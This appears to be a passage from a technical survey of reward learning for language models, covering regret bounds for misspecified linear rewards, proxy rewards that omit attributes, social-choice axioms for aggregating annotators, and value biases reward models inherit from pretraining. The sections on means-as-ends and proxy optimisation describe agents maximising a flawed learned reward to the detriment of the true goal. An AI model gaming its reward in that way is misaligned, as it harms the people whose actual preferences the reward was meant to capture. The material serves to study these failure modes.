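Better coverage reduces this amplification but doesn't always remove it. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, let the learner choose which responses to test and observe their exact rewards. By choosing about 4d·log log d + 16 responses that cover the feature directions well (roughly 17,000 if d is 2,048), and fitting by weighted least squares, the learner can keep the regret within

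2ε(1 + √(2d)).

The √(2d) factor appears because the prediction for a new response is a weighted combination of the rewards observed in training. Each of those rewards can deviate from linearity by up to ε, and the absolute weights can add up to as much as √(2d). If the weighted deviations all have the same sign, they add instead of cancelling. With d = 2,048, √(2d) is 64 and the bound is 130ε. An ε of 0.1 gives a bound of 13, which is useless unless rewards differ by more than 13.

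A cleverer learner can't always do better. A space with many dimensions can hold a huge number of unit vectors that are all nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose each response has one of these as its feature vector, and one secret response has reward 1 while all others have reward 0. Setting θ equal to the secret response's feature vector predicts 1 for that response and almost 0 for the rest, so the features approximate the reward well. But the learner can't know this θ before finding the secret response, and it can only find that response by trying them one by one.

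For some sets of features, guaranteeing a regret below δ requires at least ½·exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²)) tests. With d = 2,048, this minimum is about 3 × 10²⁷ tests for a regret of 2ε, 4.4 million for 4ε and fewer than ten for 10ε. Guaranteeing a regret close to 2ε can therefore take impractically many tests, while the method above guarantees about 130ε with a reasonable number. Neither result determines how many tests the learner needs for a regret between roughly 10ε and 130ε.

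These results apply to a language model answering one prompt, because choosing a response is a single decision among an enormous number of options. Learning from human comparisons instead of exact rewards shouldn't make the problem easier, since a learner that can see the rewards can simulate the comparisons.

Lattimore and colleagues also explain why ordinary testing misses the problem. If the test responses come from the same distribution as the training ones, the average squared error is of the order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on ε². A greedy policy shifts that distribution by picking the highest-scoring responses, where the errors can be much larger than average.

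The KL penalty makes the secret response less of a concern. Suppose the base model gives it a probability of one in a billion and the penalty has strength 0.1. The best policy under the penalty multiplies that probability by about exp(10), or 22,000, so it still produces the response only 0.002% of the time. A policy that never produces it does almost as well once the penalty is counted. The penalty doesn't help in the candour example, where both responses are common.

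### Decisions over many steps

The secret-response argument comes from work on sequential decisions. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) study a learner that makes H choices in a row, each between two options, and knows where every choice leads. The choices form a tree in which a single final state has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0. The features predict the value of every state, which is the total reward expected from there on, to within δ.

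The learner still needs at least on the order of min(2^H, exp(dδ²/16)) attempts to find a policy that earns half the possible reward with 90% probability. (The minimum also includes the number of states, but in this tree that is about 2^H.) If the features predicted the best achievable values exactly, a number of attempts polynomial in the size of the problem would be enough, because the system is deterministic. So in this theorem, the learner needs exponentially many attempts because the features are imperfect.

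How much the theorem rules out depends on the number of features, d, and the error, δ. With 2,048 features and an error of 0.1, exp(dδ²/16) is less than 4, which rules out almost nothing. With an error of 0.3, it is about 100,000. Larger hidden states provide more features, so the bound is restrictive at smaller errors.

The learner needs accurate predictions in the states a good policy will visit, but those states aren't known in advance. Du and colleagues stress that the learner can still do ordinary prediction, for which a polynomial number of examples suffices when the training and test data come from the same fixed distribution.

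A reward head that scores finished answers to single prompts doesn't face this sequential problem and is covered by the one-step results. The theorem is relevant if a developer trains a model to estimate the value of half-written responses, or trains an agent that takes many actions before anyone judges the outcome.

Du and colleagues call their lower bounds "not pathological in nature", because almost any randomly chosen set of features makes the tree hard. But pretrained features aren't random, and human preferences rarely treat one outcome as perfect and all others as equally worthless. A near miss usually earns some reward, which helps the learner find better outcomes. The theorem is therefore better evidence of what approximate linearity alone can't guarantee than of what will happen to a particular model.

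Small errors in the reward can also accumulate over many steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can collect a large reward M at its real goal, but must then spend a long time in a state that gives little reward. Suppose the learned reward also gives M/20 for being at an instrumental goal, a place that is useful only as a step on the way. An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay there forever, because M/20 per step is more than the long-run average from going on to the real goal. In a one-step problem the same error would do no harm, because M is larger than M/20.

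### Rewards that leave something out

A missing feature may leave the head unable to measure something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this as a competition for resources. The world has L attributes, and people want more of each, but a constraint limits how much of them all is possible at once. The AI system maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

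If the optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could still raise its score by lowering a missing attribute a little and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each.

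| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1, 7.1 | 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first and then does harm. The final loss is modest here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no such limit. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low. Then, for any level of utility, however bad, full optimisation of the proxy is guaranteed to end below that level if the attribute's floor is low enough.

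This is compatible with the bound of 2ε + 2E. If a missing attribute can fall without limit, the proxy's error is also unbounded, so no finite ε exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

The theorem applies only in part to a single answer. An answer has something like a budget, since the reader's attention is limited and a sentence used for reassurance can't also explain a risk. But some good qualities go together in text, so rewarding one may raise another that the head can't represent. The KL penalty also stops optimisation before the end, and in the example the best state comes partway through.

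Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation becomes safe if the system holds the missing attributes constant, and that people can keep benefiting if they regularly replace the proxy with one covering the attributes that currently matter most. Both remedies are hard to apply when nobody knows which attributes are missing.

### Are the worst cases rare?

A worst-case theorem shows only that bad problems exist. Banerjee and Gopalan (2023) argue in *Bad Values but Good Behavior* that a badly wrong reward estimate can still lead to the right choice, because the choice depends only on which response has the highest estimated reward.

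The paper's simplest example has two options and a single feature, which equals 3 for the first option and 1 for the second. The learner observes rewards directly and fits one weight. The first two rows of the table are the paper's cases, and the third swaps which option is better.

| True rewards | ε | Better option | Learner picks | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 3 | 2.75 | first | first | 0 |
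| 20 and 18 | 8.5 | first | first | 0 |
| 18 and 20 | 10.5 | second | first | 2 |

In the second row, ε is more than four times the gap between the options and 2ε is 17. The learner still makes no mistake, because any mix of data gives a weight between 20/3 and 18, and every positive weight favours the first option. In the third row, ε is similar but the learner is wrong forever. The size of ε alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether the policy will be bad.

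Banerjee and Gopalan turn this into a test for linear rewards with d features. For each set of d options with linearly independent features, one weight vector fits their true rewards exactly. If every such weight vector ranks the truly best option first, the least-squares fit to any mix of the data does too. They call problems that pass this test robust, and prove that standard algorithms learn to choose well on them, even when ε is large.

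With a single weight, the same reasoning works for comparisons, because the fitted weight must lie within the range of weights that fit the individual comparisons exactly. The candour example fails the test because the exact weight is 2 for prompts where the user asked and −2 for the others, so the outcome depends on the mix of prompts. The example with rewards 2, 3 and 1 fails for the same reason, with exact weights of 1, −0.5 and −2.

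Banerjee and Gopalan show that the robust region can be large, but they don't measure how often real human preferences fall inside it. The exponentially hard cases are probably rare, since they require a reward that provides no information about where to look. Cases like the candour example are probably common, because people want different amounts of detail, bluntness, humour and caution depending on who is asking and why. A head gets this wrong whenever its features record the request and the style but not whether the two match. A large pretrained network may well compute many of these matches already, but each one it lacks can reverse the ranking for a whole group of prompts, which an average accuracy score can easily hide.

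## Do richer features help when people disagree?

In the candour example, people agreed on a response to every prompt, and one extra feature let the head identify it. Annotators also disagree about the same response to the same prompt, and no feature of the text can resolve that disagreement. A reward model fitted to their pooled choices then works as a voting rule. Richer features can stop it from overruling preferences that everyone shares, but they can't turn conflicting preferences into one consistent ranking.

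### One weight vector per person

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats reward learning as an election. The candidates are responses with known feature vectors φ, and the voters are the people who compare them. Each voter i has a weight vector θᵢ and ranks the responses by θᵢ·φ. The developer sees the rankings but not the weights, and has to choose one θ to represent the group. The paper calls this linear social choice, after social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

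The model assumes linear realizability separately for each voter. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) makes the same assumption and justifies it with the linear representation hypothesis. This assumption is generous because it means the features contain everything that any voter cares about. If the combined reward still goes wrong, the cause can't be a missing feature.

The combined ranking must also be one that a linear head can produce, a restriction that ordinary elections don't have. With a single feature, for example, a head can rank three responses only in ascending or descending order of that feature, which allows two of the six possible rankings.

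Ge and colleagues test rules for choosing θ against two standard requirements, or axioms.

- **Pareto optimality**: if every voter prefers one response to another, the learned reward ranks them the same way.
- **Pairwise majority consistency**: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce that ranking, the rule outputs it.

Every standard voting method satisfies Pareto optimality in ordinary elections. Only some satisfy majority consistency.

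### How a head reverses a unanimous preference

Fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both axioms, as Ge and colleagues prove. Their theorem covers essentially every convex loss in use, and it holds even if each voter supplies a complete ranking, so collecting more comparisons is no remedy. (One weight vector in the published proof is wrong but easy to correct, as Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*.)

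The proof uses six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. Suppose the two features measure a response's length and accuracy, relative to some baseline. Sixty percent of voters want longer answers (weight 1) and care a lot about accuracy (weight 3). The other 40% want shorter answers (weight −2) and also value accuracy (weight 1). Every voter compares every pair of responses.

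| Response | Length | Accuracy | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −3 | 0.49 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks C above D because it gives length a weight of about 0.17 and accuracy about 0.16. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates majority consistency, because the ranking A, B, D, C agrees with the majority on every pair and the larger group's own weights produce it.

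The gap is only 0.002, but the same weights can cause larger errors on other responses. For example, voters in the larger group prefer a response that is 2 units shorter and 1 unit more accurate than C by a margin of 1, and those in the smaller group prefer it by 5, yet the head scores it 0.18 lower than C. An assistant trained on this head would give up 1 unit of accuracy for 2 units of length, a trade that every voter rejects.

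The loss function alone doesn't cause this. If the model could score each response independently, the Bradley-Terry fit would rank responses by their Borda scores, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random voter prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If everyone prefers D to C, D does at least as well as C against every other response and beats C itself, so its Borda score is higher. Here D scores 60% and C 27%. A linear head can't reproduce that difference because C and D have almost the same features.

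Free scores don't guarantee majority consistency, however. D's 60% also beats B's 53%, although 60% of voters prefer B to D.

Richer features help with the unanimous pair. A linear head on d features can give any scores to d + 1 responses, as long as their feature vectors are in general position (for example, no three on a line and no four in a plane). Scoring four responses freely therefore takes three features, and adding a feature that equals 1 for D and 0 for the others would be enough. With 2,048 features, the head could in principle score 2,049 responses freely. Preference datasets are usually much larger, and the head also has to score responses that nobody compared.

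### Why disagreement limits the weights

If all voters had the same ranking, a linear head could satisfy every comparison by pointing θ in the right direction and making it longer. Doubling θ doubles every score gap, so even the smallest correct gap eventually becomes large. Disagreement prevents this because when 60% of voters prefer A to B, the loss is high if A scores either far below or far above B. For that pair alone, the best gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the disputed comparisons together span all the feature directions, they limit the size of θ in every direction.

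Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a finite budget, and illustrate it with an example that has one voter and an explicit limit on the length of θ. In a numerical version, θ must have length 1, and the voter's weights are proportional to (0.5, 1). The three responses have features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1), so the voter ranks them a, c, b. The voter's weights, scaled to length 1, rank every pair correctly. The Bradley-Terry fit instead chooses weights of about (1.00, 0.06), which put c below b.

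This happens because two of the three comparisons involve response a, and their difference vectors point almost entirely along the first feature, with lengths of 1 and 1.1. The difference between c and b has a length of only 0.14, so widening the two long gaps lowers the loss more than correcting the short one. Frequent or long comparisons therefore use up most of the budget. In the four-response example, the disputed differences have lengths between 1 and 2.25, while the unanimous one has a length of 0.022.

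Unanimity is rare among many human raters, so the axiom may seldom apply to them. Hollender and Kraiczy apply it to training from written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. They treat each principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter. With so few voters, unanimous comparisons are common. If the learned reward reverses one, a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than another can earn a higher reward.

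### More flexible rewards or more balanced data

A more flexible head doesn't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with two features and three voters. Their construction needs 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, if the weights are also suitably bounded. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers can fail too.

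These proofs fix the reward class first and then choose responses that defeat it. If the set of responses is fixed instead, a flexible enough class can score each response independently, which preserves unanimous preferences. The theorems therefore rule out a universal guarantee but provide little information about how often a large reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

Hollender and Kraiczy also find conditions that guarantee Pareto optimality for linear rewards. The comparisons must cover all directions in feature space evenly, their difference vectors must have equal length, and at least two voters must have different weight directions. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss then gives a θ that agrees with every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that aren't in the data.

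The proof works because evenly spread data have the same distribution in every direction. For a θ of a given length, each voter's loss therefore depends only on the angle between θ and that voter's weights, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose θ gave a negative score to a direction that every voter likes. We could then tilt θ towards that direction, without changing its length, so that its angle to every voter's weights shrinks. This would lower every voter's loss, so the original θ was not the best fit.

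A counterexample in the paper shows that covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the difference vectors are longer in some directions than in others. A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. In the four-response example, this changes the weights to about −0.60 for the length feature and 1.76 for the accuracy feature, which correctly ranks D above C. But it also ranks B above A, although 60% of voters prefer A.

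Even perfectly even data does not guarantee majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether majority consistency is desirable. With two groups of voters, the axiom requires the rule to adopt the larger group's ranking entirely, so the outcome flips when a group's share passes 50%. But if the smaller group ranks the larger group's first choice last, the larger group's second choice is arguably better.

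Covering all directions evenly is much harder, and with thousands of features no realistic dataset would come close.

### Rules designed to satisfy the axioms

Ge and colleagues first tried penalising disagreement with the majority instead of with each voter. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar, common practice in which developers reduce several people's labels to the majority's choice before training. Ge and colleagues' change guarantees majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Every linear rule that uses only which response the majority prefers will reverse a unanimous preference under some set of votes.

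A rule therefore also needs to know which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues propose one called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality.

1. Give each response its Copeland score, which is the number of other responses that it beats by majority.
2. Exclude every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference.
3. For first place, choose the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some θ can put first without producing an excluded ranking.
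4. Fill the remaining places in the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed.

In the four-response example, the Copeland scores are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for D and 0 for C. A linear reward can produce that order, so the rule returns it. The rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks a response first whenever most voters do, and a winning response stays first if a voter moves it up in their ranking.

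Each check in steps 3 and 4 is a linear program that computers can solve efficiently, and the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of responses. Voters don't have to rank every response, because the rule uses only which response in each pair the majority prefers and whether the preference is unanimous, and a developer can estimate both from a sample. But the axioms cover only the responses in the election, and the rule doesn't determine which of the many weight vectors that rank those responses correctly to use. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms existing methods.

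The rule also assumes that each voter's ranking is linear. If some rankings aren't, there may be no θ that respects every unanimous preference, and the rule then returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this by giving each response c its own correction ε_c, so that its reward is θ·φ(c) + ε_c. Their algorithm lists the unanimous and majority preferences. If the majority preferences form a cycle, it drops some of them, but never a unanimous one. It then solves a linear program to find the smallest total correction that satisfies every remaining preference by a chosen margin.

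The corrected reward always satisfies both axioms, and a total correction of zero proves that a linear reward is enough. A positive total may just mean that the margin was too large. Corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so the reward for a new response is θ·φ alone. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty for every pair that θ·φ ranks incorrectly or separates by less than the margin.

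Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on votes from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each trial combined 500 of these votes and used 768 features from a frozen sentence encoder. The table shows the percentage of preferences that θ alone reversed.

| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
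|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24 | 22.71 | 17.51 |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| With the added penalty | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.39 |

The improvement is large, but the table counts reversals among the same preferences that the programs were fitted to. There are at most 3,000 of these for 768 weights, so some of the gain may be overfitting. The measure also favours the new methods because they optimise directly for majority preferences, while Bradley-Terry fits every individual vote. Even with the penalty, θ alone can't have a general guarantee, because the program uses only majority directions and the impossibility result of Ge and colleagues therefore applies to it.

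### Embedding loss and agreement cost

All of this work holds the features fixed. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens when the features change. They start from the excess loss, which is how much worse a reward model predicts pooled choices than a predictor that knows the exact share of people preferring each response. If the reward is any function of the features, the excess loss is exactly the sum of two terms.

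- The embedding loss is the cost of merging responses. If two responses have identical features, the reward model has to treat them alike, so the best it can do is predict the average preference over all the pairs it can't tell apart.
- The agreement cost is the remaining distance between those average preferences and the predictions of the reward model's scores.

Each term is an average KL divergence, as in the best-fit formula for misspecified rewards.

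Dong and colleagues illustrate the terms with three responses whose features are y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (0, 1) and y₃ = (1, 1). Two-thirds of people prefer y₁ to y₂, two-thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two-thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. This is a Condorcet cycle. Three people with consistent preferences can produce it if one ranks the responses y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃, another y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₁, and the third y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂.

If the reward model uses only the first feature, y₁ and y₃ have identical inputs and get the same score. The model then predicts that half of people prefer y₁ to y₃, when in fact one-third do. With both features, the model can give all three responses different scores, but no scores fit all three preferences. Each two-thirds preference requires a reward gap of log 2, so the gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 3·log 2, or about 2.08. But the gaps around a cycle always add up to zero, because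 each score is added once and subtracted once.

With both features, the best reward gives all three responses the same score, since the preferences are symmetric across them. The predictions are then 1/2 for every pair, the same as with one feature. The next table shows the excess loss per comparison of two different responses.

| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
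| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Adding the second feature moved the loss from one term to the other without changing the total. More generally, any reward function of a set of features is still available after more features are added, so adding features can't raise the lowest possible total loss.

This complicates the tradeoff that Dong and colleagues describe. They prove a lower bound on the total that has two parts. The first measures the information lost by merging responses, and it falls as features are added. The second reflects cycles, and its own lower bound rises as features are added. They conclude that both the smallest and the largest feature sets can be suboptimal, but a higher lower bound on one part doesn't imply that the best achievable total is higher.

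The experiments used joke ratings from the Jester dataset, rankings of sushi types, and human judgements of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The features came from two pretrained sentence encoders. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the researchers kept more dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The paper shows these results only as curves, without numerical values, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

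If each feature set contains the previous one, the intermediate minimum must come from the fitting, not the features. For reward models, Dong and colleagues fitted one score per group of indistinguishable responses using gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped short of the best fit. For DPO, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group, without refitting the rewards to the new features. Too many features can hurt when data are scarce, as the sparse heads of Yao and colleagues suggest, but this estimation problem can arise even when people agree.

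The name "agreement cost" can also mislead when the head is linear. In the candour example, two features distinguish every case, so the embedding loss is zero and the head's whole excess loss counts as agreement cost, even though nobody disagrees. The same problem affects most frozen language models, because two different texts rarely have exactly the same hidden state. The embedding loss is therefore close to zero, and the agreement cost includes both loss from real disagreement and loss that arises because the head can only compute a weighted sum of the features.

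Disagreement can also cause errors when majority preferences don't form a cycle. In the four-response example, 60% of voters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. A Bradley-Terry reward that exactly fits the first two preferences predicts that 69% prefer A to C, rather than 60%.

### Does joint training find the right features?

Training the features and the head together, as developers often do, does not necessarily settle how much detail the features should preserve. Dong and colleagues analyse a loop in which each round fits the features and the reward, then shifts the distribution of responses towards those with high rewards. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next. Both can rise if the responses that gain probability are ones the features represent poorly or people rank in cycles. In a synthetic test of ten rounds, the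 total excess loss and the embedding error both increased, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of dimensions.

The loop can only settle where every response that still has positive probability gets the same reward, because any remaining difference in reward shifts the distribution again. This result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary RLHF, since the loop has no KL penalty tying it to a reference model. The result also isn't evidence against training the features and head together on a fixed dataset, which can only lower the best achievable training loss.

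### Is the single score to blame?

The three-response cycle exists in people's preferences whichever features the model computes. Coarse features hide it by making y₁ and y₃ look the same, so a developer could mistake the remaining errors for noise. Rich features reveal the conflict, which seems an advantage. The defect is the requirement that each response get a single score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that any longer cycle contains three responses that form a cycle themselves, so developers with enough judgements per pair could look for conflicts by checking triples.

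One alternative uses pairwise preferences directly instead of a score. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for the policy whose responses do best against the strongest competing policy. Without a KL penalty, and with a fixed list of responses to one prompt, the solution is a maximal lottery, a random choice that no other choice beats on average. For the three-response cycle, the lottery picks each response a third of the time. Always giving y₁ would lose to y₃ by two to one, but the lottery ties with every response.

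Halpern and colleagues also report a welfare guarantee, assuming that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley-Terry model with utility gaps multiplied by η. A larger η means more consistent choices. Without a KL penalty, fitting a Bradley-Terry reward can leave average utility below the best possible by a factor of about η, and perhaps by as much as a multiple of η². For large η, Nash learning limits the factor to about η/2, the best any rule can guarantee from one comparison per person.

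Dropping the score doesn't protect minorities, however. In the four-response example, A beats every other response by majority, so the maximal lottery always picks A, the response the 40% like least. A greedy policy on the learned score would do the same. Avoiding this would require information that a single comparison per person can't provide. For example, an even split between two responses could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent or that two equal camps feel strongly. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the mix of voter types in linear models, under mild conditions.

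Another option is to combine preferences only when necessary. Linear social choice assumes that a separate head θᵢ represents each person's preferences exactly, so an assistant that answers one user at a time could use that user's head. Rich features are then useful because a single φ has to contain what every user cares about. Personal heads can't help when several people have to share one answer. The groups in the Habermas Machine project needed a single statement, and someone still had to decide how to weigh the five rankings.

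## Which values of the pretrained model survive preference training?

Two reward models trained on the same people's choices can disagree because they start from different pretrained networks. The theorems assume that features describe each response neutrally. If the pretrained network is already biased towards some values, part of that bias may end up in the reward, and then in the assistant.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

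*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compares ten public reward models, four based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. Its method, exhaustive token search, gives a reward model a question and scores every token in the model's vocabulary as the complete answer, which identifies the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers with certainty. An earlier study used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to test two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The top answers were variants of "Love" for the Gemma-based model and variants of "Freedom" for the Llama-based one.

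The researchers measured such differences with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers two broad dimensions of value. Agency is about achieving individual goals ("freedom", "success", "skills"), and communion is about relationships with others ("love", "family", "friends"). A second covers five moral foundations. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and recorded the median rank each reward model gave to the words for each value.

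On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (effect size 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks were normally distributed, a random result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot. Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

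The differences for agency, communion and care words reversed on the questions about the worst thing, as they should if the scores reflect values. A reward model that scored "freedom" highly as an answer to anything would rank it high on both kinds of question. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity words did not reverse, so they may reflect a bias towards certain words.

Public reward models differ in more than their base model. For example, three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. Isolating the effect of the base model therefore requires a controlled experiment.

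### Tracing the leaning back to pretraining

To check whether the language models themselves show the same pattern, Christian and colleagues first computed the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the order again reversed for questions about the worst thing. Both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions showed this pattern, so the difference existed before any preference training.

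The researchers also scored each single-token answer by the log of the ratio of Llama's probability for it to Gemma's. Up to scale, this is DPO's implicit reward with Gemma as the reference model. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios, so they multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion).

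This mostly restates the same probabilities, but it also shows that the gap generally grew with model size, possibly because larger models put more of their probability on a single answer. That would widen the gap even if their leaning were no stronger.

### The same comparisons, different starting points

For the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical comparisons and settings. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable update, here of rank 32, to some of the weight matrices. This update can change the features, so the experiment tests whether leanings survive even then.

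During training on 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models narrowed over about the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, then stabilised without closing. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rank "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

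More data helped mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons in tests on subsets of a second dataset that ranged from 13,000 to 106,000. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap didn't narrow at all during training on Skywork and remained with the largest dataset. A public pair of Gemma- and Llama-based reward models also shows a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training included a penalty that preserves the network's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the leaning towards communion.

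The evidence is limited to single-word answers and a few dimensions of value. Nobody knows whether a reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" would also reward independence in a long answer about a family quarrel. The group's earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, which is weak evidence that the pattern extends beyond single words. The models trained in the experiment were small, and their developers had already instruction-tuned the starting versions, which may have added to the leaning. LoRA may also have made the leaning more durable than full fine-tuning would have.

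The study also has no human baseline, so it can't show which family is closer to what people value. But if two reward models rank the same answers in opposite orders, at least one of the rankings doesn't match the annotators'.

### Why more comparisons may not close the gap

If the true reward were linear in both networks' features (linear realizability), and the comparisons covered the directions in which one-word answers differ, both heads would converge to the same reward differences regardless of the base model. The theorem that implies this doesn't cover LoRA training, but a lasting gap suggests that something similar to one of its assumptions has failed.

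Coverage is a likely culprit because preference datasets mostly compare chat responses, and few of those are one word long. In such a dataset, the base model's features determine how a preference about long responses extends to short ones. As explained earlier, with a penalty on its length, the best θ is a weighted sum of the training differences zᵢ. If the weights are aᵢ, the score of a new response is

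θ·φ(new) = Σᵢ aᵢ (zᵢ·φ(new)).

A head trained on preference comparisons scores a new response highly if its features resemble the differences that people liked. Suppose people prefer warm answers to cold ones, and that in two base models this difference is the vector (1, 0). In the first model, the response "Love" has features (0.8, 0.6) and "Freedom" has (0.6, 0.8), so a head trained on warmth ranks "Love" higher. In the second, the two vectors are swapped, so the same weights rank "Freedom" higher. Both heads fit the training comparisons equally well, and more comparisons about warmth wouldn't change either ranking, however many were added.

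Christian and colleagues do not settle the mechanism. If this explanation is right, a few thousand comparisons that directly contrast agency with communion might have more effect than another 100,000 ordinary ones.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models about topics such as immigration at many points during post-training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, changed these stances quickly. Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca instead raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15 points.

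Preference training on the standard UltraFeedback dataset usually changed the model's stances less. On the three topics the paper tabulates, DPO changed no stance by more than 13 points, though another method, SimPO, changed one by 27. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected responses in such datasets usually express similar values, so the pairs provide little information about values. When they built a dataset whose paired responses differed in values, preference training could reshape the model's stances. Values may therefore survive preference training because the data rarely favor different ones. Some of the surviving values come from supervised fine-tuning, not pretraining.

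### Two routes from the base model to the assistant

Even a perfect reward model wouldn't remove the base model's influence, because RLHF usually penalises the assistant for moving away from a reference model. By the formula given earlier for a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy's probabilities for any two answers satisfy

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

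The first factor comes directly from the reference model and the second from the reward model. If the reward model starts from the same network as the assistant, that network's leaning can affect both factors.

Suppose two reference models output only "Love" or "Freedom". Reference A outputs "Love" 80% of the time and reference B 20% of the time. The table shows how often the trained assistants output "Love" when β is 0.1.

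| Reward | Assistant from A | Assistant from B |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward model, equal scores | 80% | 20% |
| Same reward model, "Love" ahead by 0.2 | 97% | 65% |
| Same reward model, "Love" ahead by 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
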